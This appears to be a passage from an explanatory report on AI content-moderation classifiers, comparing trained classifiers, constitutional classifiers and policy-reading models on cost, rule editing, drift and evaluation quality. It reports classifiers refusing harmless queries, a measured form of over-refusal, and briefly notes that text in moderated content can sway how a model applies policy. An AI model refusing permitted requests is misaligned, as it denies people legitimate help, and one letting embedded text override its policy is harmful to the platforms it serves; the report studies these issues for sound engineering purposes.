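*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) requires each rule to list both the behaviour to block and the legitimate contexts to allow, such as journalism, legal discussion and support for victims. The generator can then produce harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones in subject and vocabulary.

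In these systems, the rules are the starting point for training but are not a text parameter of the finished classifier, which decides using numeric weights. The constitution shows what the developer intended, but the classifier may have learned something else if the synthetic examples represent a rule badly. Correcting the rule's wording has no effect until someone retrains the classifier.

The advantage is that less compute is needed, although Anthropic's first version still added 23.7% to the compute used to run the model it protected. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, Claude's refusal rate on harmless queries was 0.38 percentage points higher with the classifiers, a difference that was not statistically significant.

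Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) describes a system that reduced the added computation to about 1%. A very small classifier, or *probe*, checks every exchange using internal values that Claude has already computed. A more powerful classifier examines only the exchanges that the probe flags, considering the user's message and Claude's reply together. Because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal, the system can tolerate more false alarms from the probe. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports that the system uses one fortieth of the computation needed to run the baseline joint classifier.

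### What an edit costs

The three designs differ in how much work a new rule requires before it takes effect and how much each later decision costs.

| Design | Work needed to change a rule | Cost of each later decision |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on human labels | Relabel or collect examples, retrain, test | Low |
| Written rules that generate training data | Edit the rule, generate new examples, retrain, test | Low |
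| Policy-reading model | Edit the rule, test | Higher, because the model processes the policy too |

Testing appears in every row because an edit can affect more cases than its writer intended. The forum's new sentence about reporting cheaters might also exempt a post that reports one player while advertising cheats to others. Someone has to judge a sample of posts under the new rule to find such cases, but this takes far fewer labels than training does.

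A longer text policy costs more to run because it is sent with every post. Tang and Zheng give Jev's list price as $0.042 per million input tokens. If the policy has 1,000 tokens and the average post has 100, processing a million posts would cost $4.20 for the posts and $42 for the policy. Server software can reduce computation by processing a shared policy once and reusing the result, but whether the customer pays less depends on the vendor.

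A service can also lower the cost per question by asking several in one request. Tang and Zheng cite a study of contracts in which asking Jev for 17 labels instead of one raised the median response time only from 1.15 to 1.22 seconds, though network delays may have hidden some of the difference. Zentropi's *Meet CoPE-B-S1* (2026) advertises that, for a given prompt length, the cost of using a typed decision model tuned for moderation stays roughly constant as the number of policy questions grows.

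When a rule is stable and the volume of content is very large, training a classifier once may be easier to justify than repeatedly paying for a model to process a written policy. A service can save money by combining the two methods, with a small trained classifier selecting the content that a policy-reading model examines, but a new sentence in the policy then affects only the selected content. For example, a forum that begins to ban the sale of accounts would also have to make sure that the small classifier selects posts about account sales.

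### Hosted models can change

A platform that uses a vendor's hosted model doesn't fully control the classifier, even if it controls every word of the policy. For example, identical requests can get different answers. In Šuppa and Kopčan's repeat test, described earlier, 2.7% of Jev's labels changed. Another study cited by Tang and Zheng found changes in 4 of 510 labels, or 0.8%. At these rates, resending a million requests would change about 8,000 to 27,000 decisions.

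Almost all the changes Šuppa and Kopčan found were in low-confidence answers, so a service that sends such answers to human reviewers would catch most of them. Without that review, a user who appeals a moderation decision might get a different result only because the model ran again.

The vendor can also replace or modify the model without changing its name, which can change decisions even if the policy stays the same. Every early study of Jev that named a version used 1.13, so none of them could measure how much its decisions vary between versions. Šuppa and Kopčan plan to publish their recorded responses because new requests might not reproduce their results exactly.

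A platform can detect such changes by regularly reclassifying a fixed set of test posts. It can also run an open model, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, Nemotron 3.5 or CoPE-B-S1, on its own computers and decide when to upgrade.

The model receives the policy and the content through the same channel, regardless of who hosts the model, so text in the content can affect how it applies the policy.

### Evidence from vendors, field use and early papers

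Zentropi reports that some of the world's largest websites already use its CoPE models in production. Such use is good evidence that a system is fast and cheap enough for its customers, but it doesn't show how often the system makes errors. A model that applies one site's policy well may also misapply another's.

During one month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, Anthropic's newer classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries. This is more convincing evidence than a benchmark result, because false alarms depend on what users ask. But traffic alone can't be used to measure how much harmful content a classifier misses, because the correct label is unknown for most of the conversations it lets through.

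Vendors' own tests have known answers, but the vendor chooses the policies and examples, and outsiders usually can't rerun the private tests. Releasing a model's weights helps because outsiders can then test it on datasets they choose, as Li and colleagues did with OpenAI's model. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, advise platforms to start by measuring each model's accuracy on their own policy. ROOST, a non-profit that provides open safety tools, published the guide jointly with Musubi, which developed one of the models.

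Independent research on typed decision models has grown quickly but often leaves out basic checks. Of the 28 early papers that Tang and Zheng reviewed, 27 evaluated a model. The denominators below vary because each excludes papers where the check did not apply or the text was unclear about it.

| Check | Papers that included it |
|---|---|
| Whether individual decisions were correct or stable across repeated, reordered or reworded requests | 17 of 26 |
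| Confidence intervals or significance tests for the main results | 15 of 27 |
| A comparison with a classifier trained for the task, where enough labels existed | 7 of 13 |
| A comparison with label probabilities from an ordinary language model | 5 of 26 |
| Whether renaming the options changed the answers | 1 of 27 |

Some of the papers that reported equal performance used tests on which nearly every strong model got almost everything right. These were early studies of one newly released product, and later work may be more careful.

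The exception in the last row was the paper by Sun and colleagues, which found that Jev often followed the names "yes" and "no" rather than their definitions. The published evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard and Nemotron 3.5 do not include a renaming test, although "safe" and "unsafe" also have strong ordinary meanings. A first-aid forum might allow graphic descriptions of wounds that most platforms would call unsafe, so its moderators would have good reason to run the two-call test described earlier before relying on either model.
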